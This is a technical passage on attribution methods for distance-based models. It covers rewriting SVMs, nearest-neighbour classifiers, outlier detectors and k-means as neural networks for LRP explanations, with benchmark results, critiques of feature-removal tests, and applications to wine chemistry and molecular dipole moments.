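In the three-point machine, $g$ is 1.325, but the two attributions sum to 1.93 at $\eta=1$ and 5.93 at $\eta=0$. The gap between $g$ and this sum has an exact formula when $\eta=1$, $\beta=\gamma$ and there is no offset.

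Taking the logarithm of $p_i=e^{-\gamma d_i}/\sum_{i'}e^{-\gamma d_{i'}}$ and rearranging gives

$$d_i=\operatorname{smin}_{i'}\{d_{i'}\}-\tfrac1\gamma\log p_i$$

Averaging both sides with the weights $p_i$ turns the last term into an entropy, $H_+=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$. This measures how widely the weights are spread. It is zero if one example has all the weight and $\log n$ if $n$ examples share it equally. The negative class has a corresponding entropy $H_-$. Since $z_{ij}=d_j-d_i$, subtracting the two averages gives

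$$\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,z_{ij}=g(x)+\frac{H_--H_+}{\gamma}$$

At the midpoint, a detection unit's output is $b_{ij}$ rather than zero, so the features of one pair add up to $z_{ij}-b_{ij}$. Combining the two results gives

$$g(x)-\sum_s\mathcal E_{1,s}(x)=\sum_{i,j}p_i\,p_j\,b_{ij}+\frac{H_+-H_-}{\gamma}$$

In the three-point machine, the averaged bias is −0.69 and the entropy term is 0.09. Together they give a gap of −0.60, which accounts for the difference between 1.93 and 1.325.

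The biases and the entropy term represent influences on the score that do not belong to any feature. The biases come from the support vectors' learned weights. The entropy term reflects how many examples contribute. If 100 positive support vectors are equally close to the input, the positive class counts as closer than any single one of them, but no input feature explains why there are 100.

For $\eta<1$ there is a further term, because the reference point is no longer the midpoint. The gap then also includes

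$$-(1-\eta)\Big(\sum_i p_i\|u_i\|^2-\sum_j p_j\|u_j\|^2\Big)$$

which depends on where zero lies. At $\eta=0$ it is −4 in the three-point machine and makes up most of the gap.

An offset can leave almost the entire score unattributed. With $\theta=-0.1$ and the input at $(2.5,0)$, $g$ is 2.01, but the attributions at $\eta=1$ add up to only −0.02. The offset's virtual support vector, which has nearly all the weight on the negative side, is at the input, so its squared difference is zero on every feature. The machine assigns the input to the positive class because it is close to $(2,0)$, and closeness in every direction is hard to attribute to any particular feature. Kauffmann and colleagues had the same difficulty when explaining why an input is *not* an outlier, and concluded that naming the nearby support vectors explains this better than listing features.

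For nearest neighbours, the attributions add up to $g$ at $\kappa=0$ and $\eta=1$, since the network has no biases and only one pair has weight. With a wider band, they generally don't. In the six-point vote, the attributions with $\kappa=1$ add up to 0.81 instead of 2. The total can even have the wrong sign. If the three nearest positive examples are at squared distances 1, 2 and 30, and the three nearest negative ones at 3, 4 and 5, the positive class wins with $g=4-2=2$. But the average squared distances are 11 and 4, so the attributions at $\eta=1$ add up to −7.

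Whether this matters depends on how one uses the attributions. Ranking the features doesn't require the attributions to add up to a particular total, but saying that a feature accounts for 40% of the evidence does. Anyone making that kind of claim should report the gap as a separate entry. Kauffmann and colleagues did something similar in their derivation by treating the bias as an additional input with its own share of the relevance.

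### Recommended settings

Bley and colleagues derive the settings from the classifier's own parameters, using rules that they chose on synthetic datasets:

| Classifier | Linear layer | Pooling layers |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | $\eta=0.4\log_{10}\gamma+0.4$, limited to the range 0 to 1 | $\beta=\gamma$ |
| Nearest neighbours | $\eta=0.8$ | $\kappa=(k-1)/2$ |

For support vector machines, $\eta$ is 0 up to $\gamma=0.1$, then rises to 0.4 at $\gamma=1$, 0.8 at $\gamma=10$ and 1 at about $\gamma=32$. A machine with a small $\gamma$ is nearly linear, so a single reference point for all pairs makes sense. With a large $\gamma$, only a few pairs matter for each input, and their midpoints lie near the part of the boundary that decides that input's class.

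The rule for $\eta$ assumes that the median distance between training examples is 1. Data on another scale can be converted, because multiplying all distances by a constant and dividing $\gamma$ by its square gives the same machine. If the support vectors of the three-point machine were its whole training set, the median distance would be 2. Halving all distances would change $\gamma$ from 1 to 4, for which the rule gives $\eta\approx0.64$ instead of 0.4. The attribution, in the original units and with the original zero point, would then be about $(3.37,-0.01)$.

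The nearest-neighbour settings use the widest band, so $\kappa=1$ for the six-point vote. Shifting the features to an average of zero and setting $\eta=0.8$ gives about $(-2.33,2.57)$, which has the same signs as the smoothed attribution at $\eta=1$. For a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier, the widest band is $\kappa=0$, so there is no smoothing.

### Other methods that the rewriting makes usable

Other attribution methods can also be applied to $g$. For nearest neighbours, $g$ makes gradient-based methods possible and gives the other methods a graded score instead of a vote. The table compares the results for the six-point vote at $(1,1)$, with the reference point at $(0,0)$.

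| Method | On the vote $f$ | On the rewritten score $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | (0, 0) | (6, 2) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | (3.6, 1.4) |
| Occlusion | (2, 2) | (4.56, 2.16) |
| Shapley values | (1, 1) | (3.7, 1.3) |

The Integrated Gradients path from the reference point to the input crosses three regions, each with a different deciding pair. The slopes are $(2,8)$ over the first tenth of the path, $(2,-0.4)$ over the next half and $(6,2)$ over the rest. Their average over the path is $(3.6,1.4)$. The two components add up to 5, which equals the change in $g$ from −3 to 2. The method's guarantee of this equality holds because $g$ is continuous.

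Occlusion and Shapley values can be applied to the vote, but they give both features the same value, because setting either one to zero turns the vote from 1 to −1. On $g$, removing the first feature lowers the score to −2.56, while removing the second lowers it only to −0.16. A graded score also helps in the more common case where removing one feature leaves the vote unchanged. Bley and colleagues suspect that such unchanged votes are why occlusion performed poorly on the nearest-neighbour classifiers in their tests.

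Support vector machines already have a graded score, but the rewriting still helps occlusion when the bumps are narrow. For example, suppose a machine with $\gamma=10$ has a positive support vector at $(1,1)$ and a negative one at $(-1,1)$, both with weight 1, and no offset. For the input $(1,1)$ and a reference point at zero, occlusion on $f$ gives both features about 1.00, although the two classes do not differ on the second feature. The rewritten score is $g(x)=4x_1$, so occlusion on $g$ gives the first feature 4 and the second 0.

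Using $g$ does not make occlusion, Shapley sampling or Integrated Gradients faster. Evaluating $g$ requires computing the same distances as evaluating $f$, and these methods still have to evaluate it many times for each explanation.

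## Tests of accuracy and two uses on real data

There are no known correct attributions for a distance-based classifier, so Bley and colleagues tested theirs with feature flipping. This test removes an input's features one at a time, starting with the one with the highest attribution. Each removal scores +1 if the classifier still chooses the original class and −1 if it has switched. The average score over all removals and inputs is essentially the area under the flipping curve (AUFC). A lower AUFC is better because it means that removing the top-ranked features changed the decision sooner.

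If an input has ten features, and its class switches at the third removal and stays switched, two removals score +1 and eight score −1, so the AUFC is −0.6. An AUFC of 0 means the classifier kept its original decision for half of the removals, and 0.5 means it did so for three quarters.

A removed feature still needs a value, because the classifier cannot measure distances without one. Bley and colleagues drew new values from a kernel density estimate, a smooth model of the training data, conditioned on the remaining features. With a Gaussian kernel, this is much like picking a training example that resembles the input on the remaining features and copying its values for the removed ones. This produces a more plausible input than setting every removed feature to zero.

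The test suits attributions of the rewritten score $g$ because it records only the predicted class, which is always the same for $g$ and the original score $f$. It also uses only the order in which an attribution ranks the features, so having the wrong total does not affect the result.

### Results on eleven datasets

Bley and colleagues used two sets of medical images with 784 pixels each (BreastMNIST and PneumoniaMNIST) and nine tables of measurements with 6 to 49 features each. In some of the tables, the original target was a number, which they split into two classes. In the concrete data, for example, the positive class is the strongest 10% of samples. They trained one support vector machine and one nearest-neighbour classifier on each dataset and set aside 300 examples to explain. They must have set aside fewer for the smallest datasets, since Breast Cancer has only 286 examples in total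 and Catalyst has 300.

LRP was compared with five other methods on the support vector machines: Gradient × Input, sensitivity analysis, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion. Sensitivity analysis ranks features by the squared slope of $f$ and ignores their values. Integrated Gradients averaged the slopes at 10 points, SHAP sampled 10 random orders of the features, and occlusion replaced each feature with its average. Only SHAP and occlusion were compared with LRP on the nearest-neighbour classifiers, because the other three methods rely on slopes and the slope of a vote is zero. The table shows the AUFC for LRP and for the best of the other methods.

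| Dataset | Support vectors: LRP | Best rival | Nearest neighbours: LRP | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST | 0.040 | 0.185 (occlusion) | 0.267 | 0.718 (occlusion) |
| Breast Cancer | 0.503 | 0.505 (four methods) | 0.458 | 0.618 (SHAP) |
| Car Evaluation | 0.058 | 0.023 (SHAP) | 0.111 | 0.067 (SHAP) |
| Catalyst | −0.116 | −0.186 (occlusion) | 0.369 | 0.487 (SHAP) |
| Concrete | 0.655 | 0.678 (two methods) | 0.751 | 0.791 (SHAP) |
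| Diabetes Risk | 0.234 | 0.318 (occlusion) | 0.278 | 0.413 (SHAP) |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 0.354 | 0.494 (occlusion) | 0.189 | 0.850 (SHAP) |
| Raisin | 0.611 | 0.601 (SHAP) | 0.623 | 0.632 (SHAP) |
| Real Estate | 0.385 | 0.383 (SHAP) | 0.396 | 0.425 (SHAP) |
| Rice | 0.696 | 0.647 (sensitivity analysis) | 0.683 | 0.661 (SHAP) |
| Wine Quality | 0.277 | 0.326 (SHAP) | 0.393 | 0.426 (SHAP) |

For the support vector machines, LRP came first on six datasets, second on two and third on three. For the nearest-neighbour classifiers, it came first on nine and second on two.

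The image datasets account for much of LRP's advantage. On PneumoniaMNIST, the nearest-neighbour classifier kept its original decision for about 59% of the removals when they followed LRP's order, and for more than 92% when they followed SHAP's. Averaged over all 11 nearest-neighbour classifiers, the AUFC is 0.41 for LRP and 0.55 for SHAP, but without the two image datasets the averages are 0.45 and 0.50. For the support vector machines, LRP averages 0.34 and occlusion, the next-best method on average, 0.38. Without the image datasets, these averages are 0.37 and 0.39.

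SHAP and occlusion have difficulty with images because a single pixel rarely changes a vote. The PneumoniaMNIST classifier uses $k=7$, so its score can take only eight values, and most of the 784 steps in a random order probably don't change it. Many pixels then get an attribution of zero, which makes their ranking arbitrary. Ten orders are too few to fix this. SHAP doesn't have this problem on small tables. Car Evaluation has six features, so evaluating all 64 subsets would take about as much computation as the ten orders did, and SHAP beat LRP there for both classifiers.

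For each dataset, Bley and colleagues also report the largest standard deviation among the methods. In four of LRP's 15 first places, its lead was smaller than this standard deviation: Breast Cancer and Concrete for support vectors, and Raisin and Real Estate for nearest neighbours. LRP lost on Car Evaluation and Rice by more than the standard deviation for both classifiers. These comparisons are rough, since every method explained the same inputs and a test on the paired differences would be more informative.

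The AUFC also depends on how evenly a dataset splits into classes. After the last removal, a random draw from the density estimate has replaced the whole input. If 90% of the classifier's predictions fall in one class, as they might for Concrete, it puts the original input and the random draw in the same class 82% of the time. This gives an average score of 0.64 at the last step, however good the attribution was. All six methods scored between 0.655 and 0.738 on the Concrete support vector machine, so their high scores may reflect the class sizes more than the quality of the explanations.

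On Breast Cancer, cross-validation chose $\gamma=0.01$, which makes the support vector machine nearly linear. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP agree on linear functions, and all four scored 0.505. LRP's 0.503 is no real improvement. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) proved in *Back to the Baseline* that Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion are optimal for a linear model when the test replaces removed features with zero. When the test adds uniform random noise to the features instead, ranking them by slope alone is optimal.

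The result about noise might help explain why sensitivity analysis did best on Rice, even though it came last on nine of the other ten support vector machines. If the remaining features almost determine the removed one, resampling gives it a value close to its old one, which is more like adding noise than setting it to zero. But sensitivity analysis came last on Raisin, which also consists of closely related measurements of size and shape, so something else must differ between the two datasets.

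Mixed results like these are common for tabular data. In a controlled benchmark, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also found that no attribution method was best under all conditions, and it recommends choosing a method by its measured accuracy instead of its reputation.

### Separating the rewriting from the propagation

Bley and colleagues tested how much the rewriting and the rules for passing relevance backwards each improve the attributions for support vector machines. They applied Gradient × Input to the original score, then to the rewritten score, and finally applied their LRP rules to the rewritten score instead. Rewriting alone lowered the AUFC on all 11 datasets. The LRP rules generally lowered it further, and both improvements tended to be largest at high $\gamma$. Together, the two steps reduced the AUFC from 0.589 to 0.354 on PneumoniaMNIST, but only from 0.706 to 0.696 on Rice.

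On Breast Cancer, with $\gamma=0.01$, the recommended settings make LRP identical to Gradient × Input on the rewritten score, so the change from 0.505 to 0.503 comes entirely from the rewriting, not from the LRP rules.

The ablation is good evidence that the rewriting helps Gradient × Input. It does not show whether LRP is the best way to explain the rewritten score $g$, because the other rivals in the benchmark explained only $f$ or the raw vote, although they could have been applied to $g$ too. If occlusion on $g$ matched LRP, the case for the network would be just as strong, but the case for the propagation rules would be weaker.

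There is no ablation for nearest-neighbour classifiers. One could have started from SHAP on the vote, though not from Gradient × Input on the vote. Comparing SHAP on the vote, SHAP on $g$, Gradient × Input on $g$ and LRP would have shown where the gain came from. Without this comparison, the fall from 0.850 to 0.189 on PneumoniaMNIST does not show whether the gain came almost entirely from replacing a vote with a graded score or whether averaging over many neighbours during propagation also contributed a lot.

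### Settings tuned on the same measure

LRP also had an advantage because Bley and colleagues chose its settings to minimise the AUFC, the measure later used in the comparison. They generated 130 artificial classification problems, each with 2,000 examples and 20 features, and varied the balance of the classes, the number of clusters per class and the share of informative features. They used a grid search to find the best $\gamma$ and $k$ for each problem. For every value of $\gamma$ and $k$ in the grid, they took five problems on which that value was best, explained 100 test points in each, and varied one LRP setting at a time.

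These searches produced the recommended settings. For support vector machines, making the pooling layers stiffer or softer than the machine did not help. For nearest neighbours, the best reference point did not depend noticeably on $k$.

This tuning used no real datasets, so it could not have fitted the settings to peculiarities of the 11 test datasets, but it could have fitted them to peculiarities of the measure, such as how the test fills in removed features. The competing methods were not tuned in a comparable way, although their scores also depend on settings such as the reference point and the number of samples.

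Two recent papers optimised a measure like this directly. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained a neural network to produce attributions that optimise the area under an insertion curve, which records how the model's output recovers as features return in order of importance. Their attributions had better removal and insertion scores than those of competing methods and also did well on other measures, so optimising the measure need not ruin an explanation. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), which also optimised the insertion curve and then examined the model's hidden computations, is more pessimistic. It reports that black images with no content can be enough to produce high confidence.

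The LRP rules have only a few adjustable numbers, which leaves much less room for this than a trained network does. Gradient × Input on the rewritten score has none, and it still improved on Gradient × Input on $f$ for every dataset, so the tuning cannot explain the gain from rewriting. The tuning matters more for the further gain from the LRP rules and for close results, such as the margin of 0.009 on the Raisin nearest-neighbour classifier.

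### How reliable feature-removal tests are

The choice of replacement values can change which method ranks best. Picard and colleagues tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier, using over 2,000 images, and found that the ranking depended heavily on whether removed pixels were replaced with zero, noise, a local average or something else. In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) compared LRP with two other methods on a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits, and found the same effect. When noise replaced the pixels, LRP was the worst of the three, scoring 25.2 against 20.2 for the best (lower is better). When blurring replaced them, LRP was the best, at 19.3. On PneumoniaMNIST, they could make any of the three methods rank best by choosing among common test settings.

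Changing the classifier or the data has similar effects. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight methods on six types of neural network and four image datasets, removing either the most or the least important pixels first. The ranking of the methods varied across conditions.

These studies show that a single replacement rule is not enough to settle a close ranking. They examined neural networks for images, so they do not show that another rule would change the benchmark results for distance-based classifiers. Wickstrøm and colleagues recommend ranking the methods under many reasonable settings and averaging the ranks. This takes a lot of computation for large networks but should be practical for most of the small tables in the benchmark.

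A half-erased input may look like nothing in the training data, a problem that Bley and colleagues avoid by using a density estimate to resample the removed features. Picard and colleagues found that none of the common image replacements both removed information and kept the images realistic. A density estimate faces the same trade-off when features are correlated. If two features are near copies of each other, the resampled value of one will be close to the original as long as the other is still there, so removing it has little effect even if the classifier relies on it. For BreastMNIST, the estimate also has to model 784 pixels from fewer than 780 images, because some of the dataset's 780 are set aside for validation and explanation.

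The benchmark could also give LRP an advantage over methods that compare the input with an average. It fills in a removed feature with a Gaussian density estimate, which draws on training examples close to the input, and LRP computes its attributions from the distances to such examples. Nobody has tested whether this affects the results, but repeating the benchmark with a replacement rule that doesn't use distances would help to settle the question.

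Occlusion had the opposite problem. It measured the effect of setting a feature to its average, but the test resampled the feature. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* (2026), which ranks columns in relational databases, used the same replacement rule in its test as in nearly all the methods it compared. The exception, Mask Learning, ranked the columns very differently from the others and also behaved differently in the test. This could be due to the mismatch in replacement rules or to the method itself. A fairer version of the benchmark would let occlusion and SHAP use the density estimate too.

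Bley and colleagues did not report a score for a random order of features. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, a study of breast scans, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) show why this control matters. When they removed parts of a scan by painting them black, a random order scored 0.355 and the explanation methods scored between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test barely separated the methods from chance. When they instead hid the same parts from the network's attention mechanism, a random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods scored 0.336. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) likewise found that existing removal tests are often poor at separating valid attributions from random ones.

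On Concrete, where all the scores are close together, a comparison with a random order would show whether any of the methods had found features that matter. On PneumoniaMNIST, it would show whether SHAP's score of 0.850 for nearest neighbours is better than guessing. If it isn't, LRP's large lead there is mainly over methods that failed completely.

A good AUFC on medical images also doesn't mean that the highlighted pixels show disease. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) took attribution maps for chest X-rays, brain scans and pressure recordings from the oesophagus, and deleted everything outside the regions that experts had marked as diseased. The resulting maps should score better on a test of medical relevance, but they did not score better on removal tests for any of the three datasets. The classifier may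 have used information outside the marked regions, or the replaced pixels may have disrupted its predictions, and Geiger and colleagues could not tell which. Poolpol and colleagues add that a faithful explanation can still be clinically useless if the model relies on a misleading pattern in the data.

### Sugar, salt and acidity in white wine

Bley and colleagues then used their method to look for patterns in data on Portuguese white wines. The data contain 11 chemical measurements for each of about 4,900 wines, and a quality score that is the median rating from at least three blind tasters. An earlier analysis showed which measurements most influenced a support vector machine's predictions, but not whether they raised or lowered the predicted quality. Attributions can show this because they can be positive or negative.

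Bley and colleagues trained support vector machines to separate wines rated above and below 5, once with $\gamma=0.0001$ and once with $\gamma=0.2$. They split the data into five parts and explained each wine's classification using a machine not trained on that wine. They then plotted the attribution of each measurement against its value.

With the smaller $\gamma$, the plots were close to straight lines. This would happen with any wine data, because a machine with such a small $\gamma$ is almost linear and the recommended reference point is then zero, so each attribution is the feature's value times a nearly constant slope. The lines show whether a measurement counted for or against quality in the machine, but they could not have revealed an optimal value or an interaction between measurements.

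With the larger $\gamma$, the pattern for sugar was curved, and moderate amounts were best. Attributions can show such a pattern. If the score peaks at the average sugar level, where the standardised value is zero, the slope is positive below the peak and negative above it. The attribution is the slope times the value, so it is negative on both sides. A wine at the peak gets an attribution of zero for sugar, even though its sugar level is ideal, because the attribution measures the difference from an average wine.

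The effect of sugar also depended on the amount of chloride, a component of salt. In wines with little chloride, predicted quality was highest at intermediate sugar levels, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar consistently lowered it. Acidity raised the predicted quality of sweet wines and lowered that of wines with little sugar. Bley and colleagues suggest that sugar may make salty wines taste saltier and that sweetness and acidity balance each other, citing research on taste for both effects.

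The plots are evidence about what the support vector machine learned. The explanations for two machines trained on the same wines differed on the role of sugar, so at least one explanation partly reflects the model rather than the wines. One would normally trust the more accurate machine, but Bley and colleagues do not report how accurate either was. Their benchmark indirectly supports the nonlinear machine, because cross-validation chose $\gamma=10$ for the wine data, the joint highest value for any dataset. This suggests that curved patterns and interactions help to predict the ratings. However, the benchmark split the wines at the median score and may have scaled the data differently.

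Even an accurate classifier would not show that adding sugar to a salty wine makes it taste worse. The data describe wines as they were made, and sweet wines may differ from dry ones in grape, region or price. A classifier trained only on chemical measurements would attribute some of the effects of those differences to sugar. The claimed interaction can be checked more simply, without attributions, by grouping the wines by chloride and plotting the share of well-rated wines against sugar in each group. Testing whether sugar itself is responsible would require adding it to otherwise identical wines and having people taste them.

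### Dipole moments of molecules

The second application concerns the dipole moment, which measures how far the positive and negative charges in a molecule are separated. Predicting its size is a regression problem, so Bley and colleagues used kernel ridge regression, which they can rewrite in the same way. They took two sets of isomers from QM9, a collection of about 130,000 small molecules. One set has 6,094 molecules with the formula C₇H₁₀O₂, and the other has 5,858 with the formula C₇H₁₁NO. Isomers have the same atoms in different arrangements, so differences in dipole moment within a set must come from the arrangement.

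The model needs each molecule as a list of numbers, and they compared two ways of producing it. A Coulomb matrix has an entry for every pair of atoms, equal to the product of their nuclear charges divided by the distance between them. The "bag of bonds" lists the distances themselves, sorted by length within each type of pair, such as carbon and hydrogen. The average errors on new molecules, in debye, the usual unit of dipole moments, were lower with the bag of bonds:

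| Isomer set | Bag of bonds | Coulomb matrix |
|---|---|---|
| C₇H₁₀O₂ | 0.465 | 0.513 |
| C₇H₁₁NO | 0.403 | 0.477 |

Bley and colleagues show explanations for one molecule with a high dipole moment from each set. With either representation, the pairs of atoms that raised the prediction lined up in a particular direction across the molecule, and oxygen atoms at its edge were important. This makes chemical sense because oxygen attracts electrons and so becomes slightly negative. Bley and colleagues conclude that the model treats the molecule roughly as two centres of opposite charge.

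The model using the bag of bonds relied most on medium and long distances, often between hydrogen and another atom, while the model using the Coulomb matrix relied on short distances between heavier atoms, such as two carbons. Bley and colleagues trace this difference to how the matrix weights the pairs. For example, two carbon atoms 1.5 ångströms apart have a matrix entry of $36/1.5=24$. Moving them 0.1 ångströms further apart lowers it to 22.5, a change of 1.5. For a carbon and a hydrogen atom 5 ångströms apart, the same movement lowers the entry from 1.20 to 1.18, a change of about 0.024. The Gaussian kernel squares these changes, so unless the entries are rescaled first, the carbon pair's movement counts about 4,000 times as much, whereas both movements count equally in the bag of bonds.

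A molecule's dipole moment doesn't depend on how the molecule is represented, so the contrast between short and long distances comes from the models and their inputs. The evidence for the role of the outer oxygen atoms is stronger, because that role appears with both representations and agrees with basic electrostatics. But two molecules are a small sample, and Bley and colleagues chose molecules with high dipole moments, which would be expected to show a clear separation of charge.

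The explanations may also use a different reference level from the one a chemist needs. The formula that Bley and colleagues give has no offset, so the explanations compare each prediction with zero. The size of a dipole moment is never negative, so nearly every molecule should be above zero. A chemist would probably want to know why one isomer has a larger dipole moment than the others, which requires comparing its prediction with a level near the average of the set.

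Unlike the wine patterns, these explanations can be checked by computer. Quantum chemistry programs can calculate how a molecule's dipole moment changes when an atom moves, so researchers could shift the oxygen atoms that the model relies on, shift other atoms by the same amount, and compare the changes. If the results disagree with the explanation, running the regression model on the same altered molecules would show whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

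## Outlier detectors, clusterings and dataset distances rewritten the same way

The Berlin researchers rewrote outlier detectors and clusterings as neural networks before they turned to classifiers, and in 2025 they did the same for a measure of the distance between two datasets. All of these models work with distances, but not all of them compare two classes. Their networks therefore have different layers, and some reproduce more than the sign of the original output.

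### One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine learns from examples of a single class and gives a low score to inputs that don't resemble them. Its score is a kernel sum in which all the weights are positive and add up to 1:

$$f(x)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,e^{-\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2}$$

In their 2018 paper, Kauffmann and colleagues argue that explaining why an input is typical requires a different network from explaining why it is an outlier. An input is typical if it resembles *any* stored example, which suggests computing similarities and taking their maximum. The kernel sum is a soft version of that maximum. An input is an outlier only if it is far from *all* the stored examples, which suggests computing distances and checking whether their minimum is large. Detecting outliers by similarity would require a template for every possible kind of outlier.

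The logarithm turns the first network into the second:

$$o(x)=-\log f(x)=-\log\sum_j e^{-h_j},\qquad h_j=\gamma\|x-u_j\|^2-\log\alpha_j$$

The outlier score $o$ is a soft minimum of the scaled squared distances $h_j$. With one support vector and $\gamma=1$, inputs at distances 3 and 4 have kernel sums of about 0.0001 and 0.0000001, both practically zero, but outlier scores of 9 and 16.

Relevance first goes to the support vectors in proportion to their shares $p_j$ of the kernel sum, and then to the features in proportion to squared differences:

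$$R_s=\sum_j p_j\,\min\{o,\ \gamma\|x-u_j\|^2\}\;\frac{(x_s-u_{js})^2}{\|x-u_j\|^2}$$

The minimum stops a support vector from passing on more relevance than its distance accounts for. For example, with $\gamma=1$, support vectors at $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$ with weights of one half, and the input $(3,0)$, the outlier score is 9.67. The first feature receives 8.96 of this and the second 0.05. The remaining 0.66 comes from the weight of one half on the nearer support vector and doesn't belong to either feature.

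Unlike the attributions for classifiers, these can't be negative, because there is no second class whose squared differences could be subtracted.

With no second class, there is also more freedom in choosing the kernel. The same logarithm works for the Laplacian kernel, because an outlier detector doesn't need linear units. For the Student kernel, $1/(a+\|x-u\|^2)$, Kauffmann and colleagues divide the number of support vectors by the kernel sum. The result is the harmonic mean of the values $(a+\|x-u_j\|^2)/\alpha_j$, which depends mostly on the small values. For example, the harmonic mean of 1 and 9 is 1.8, while their ordinary mean is 5.

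### Testing the outlier explanations

Kauffmann and colleagues built a test in which they knew where the anomaly was. Each image consisted of two panels. In the training images, the left panel showed a handwritten digit of one class, such as a zero, and the right panel was blank. They then tested three kinds of image:

| Test image | Where the relevance should go |
|---|---|
| Correct digit on the left, blank on the right | Nowhere |
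| Correct digit on the left, another digit on the right | Right panel |
| Wrong digit on the left, another digit on the right | Both panels |

They compared their method with a normal distribution that treats pixels as independent, whose score splits into one term per pixel. Both methods handled the first two kinds of image well, apart from giving a little relevance to normal images. On the third kind, the normal distribution assigned little relevance to the wrong digit on the left. It divides each squared deviation by the pixel's variance, and the right panel hardly varied in training, so any mark there outweighs everything else.

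This is good evidence that the one-class machine and its explanation work together. It doesn't show that the propagation rules explain the machine better than other methods would, because the comparison was with a different model.

The second test did compare explanations of the same model. Kauffmann and colleagues trained one-class machines on small patches from CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs, and ran a version of the feature-flipping test. Replacing a pixel can make an image more anomalous, so instead of replacing pixels, they set each pixel's differences from all the support vectors to zero and recorded how fast the outlier score fell. For every kernel shown in the main comparison, their method outperformed sensitivity analysis, the squared difference from the nearest support vector, the squared difference from an average, an edge detector and a random order.

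The test favours attributions built from squared differences, because it removes those same differences from the model. With a single support vector, squared difference would give the best possible ranking of the features. Attribution by squared difference from the nearest support vector has the same advantage, and with exponential kernels it tended to do about as well as the full method. Using distances therefore seems to matter more than spreading relevance over several support vectors.

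Such explanations have to be read literally, as an application to online comments shows. The model learned from comments that annotators considered neutral, with one feature for the presence of each word. In a sarcastic insult that began with "Fantastic!", that word received the most relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues point out that this was only because neutral comments seldom contain the word, not because the model had detected the irony. Common words such as "the" and "to" also received relevance when they were missing from a comment.

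### An inspection model that relied on the wrong detail

In their 2018 experiments, Kauffmann and colleagues smoothed images when resizing them because the method was sensitive to the jagged artefacts that crude resizing leaves. Later research studied this sensitivity in its own right.

Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, reported that outlier detectors often give correct answers based on the wrong features. They attributed this more to the structure of the detectors than to the data. The effect is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language.

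Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, then explained one such failure and repaired it. Their detector, D2Neighbors, computes a soft minimum of the squared distances between a product photograph and photographs of flawless products. They kept the five product categories on which it worked well, including bottles, pills and toothbrushes. The explanations mostly highlighted the defects, but a noticeable part of the relevance fell on irrelevant background.

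To find out why, they split the relevance by spatial frequency as well as by pixel. Low frequencies describe broad shapes and high frequencies describe fine detail. Converting pixels to frequencies is a rotation, which leaves squared distances unchanged, so the squared-difference rule works for frequencies too. Most of the background relevance came from high frequencies.

That finding implied that the detector would perform worse if fine detail disappeared, even in better images. The researchers tested this by switching to a resizing method that smooths jagged edges. The table gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine how many defects a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct.

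| Detector | Original resizing | Smoother resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with a blur added first | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, a detector based on a neural network | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with a blur added first | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defective products that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoother images have lower outlier scores, so fewer of them reach the alarm threshold. Resetting the threshold might recover some of the loss, but the blur nearly eliminated the loss without a threshold change.

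This is stronger evidence that an explanation is useful than a flipping test provides. The explanation led to a prediction about how the model would fail under new conditions, the model failed in that way, and removing the suspected cause fixed the failure. This doesn't show that the propagation rules were essential, since another attribution method might have revealed the same reliance on fine detail.

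### Clusterings

The k-means algorithm represents each group of data, or cluster, by its average, called the centroid. An input belongs to the cluster with the nearest centroid. In 2019, Kauffmann and colleagues started from a softer version that gives each cluster a probability. Let $o_k$ be the outlier score of the input for cluster $k$, and let $\beta$ set how sharply the probabilities favour the nearest cluster:

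$$P_c=\frac{e^{-\beta o_c}}{\sum_k e^{-\beta o_k}}$$

The probability of *not* belonging to cluster $c$ has the same denominator, which cancels in the odds:

$$\log\frac{P_c}{1-P_c}=\log\frac{e^{-\beta o_c}}{\sum_{k\ne c}e^{-\beta o_k}}=-\log\sum_{k\ne c}e^{-\beta(o_k-o_c)}$$

The right-hand side is $\beta$ times a soft minimum of the differences $o_k-o_c$ over all competing clusters. For standard k-means, $o_k$ is the squared distance to the centroid $\mu_k$, so $\|x\|^2$ cancels in each difference, leaving a linear unit with weight vector $2(\mu_c-\mu_k)$. The network needs only one unit per competing cluster, because the centroids replace the individual examples.

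Suppose cluster A has its centroid at $(0,0)$, B at $(4,0)$ and C at $(0,2)$, and the input is $(1,0)$. The squared distances are 1, 9 and 5, so the input belongs to A. The unit for B gives 8 and the unit for C gives 4. With $\beta=1$, the log-odds are 3.98, close to the ordinary minimum of 4.

The 2021 revision by Kauffmann and colleagues uses that ordinary minimum as the score and measures each feature from the midpoint between the two centroids. With $\beta=1$ when sharing out the relevance, C receives 3.93 of the 4 points and B receives 0.07. The input differs from C only in the second feature and is equally far from A and C in the first, so all of C's share goes to the second feature. All of B's share goes to the first. The 2019 version measured features from zero, which would give the second feature nothing because its value at the input is zero. The midpoint attributions also add up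 to the score, and with only two clusters they are the Shapley values for a reference point at the midpoint.

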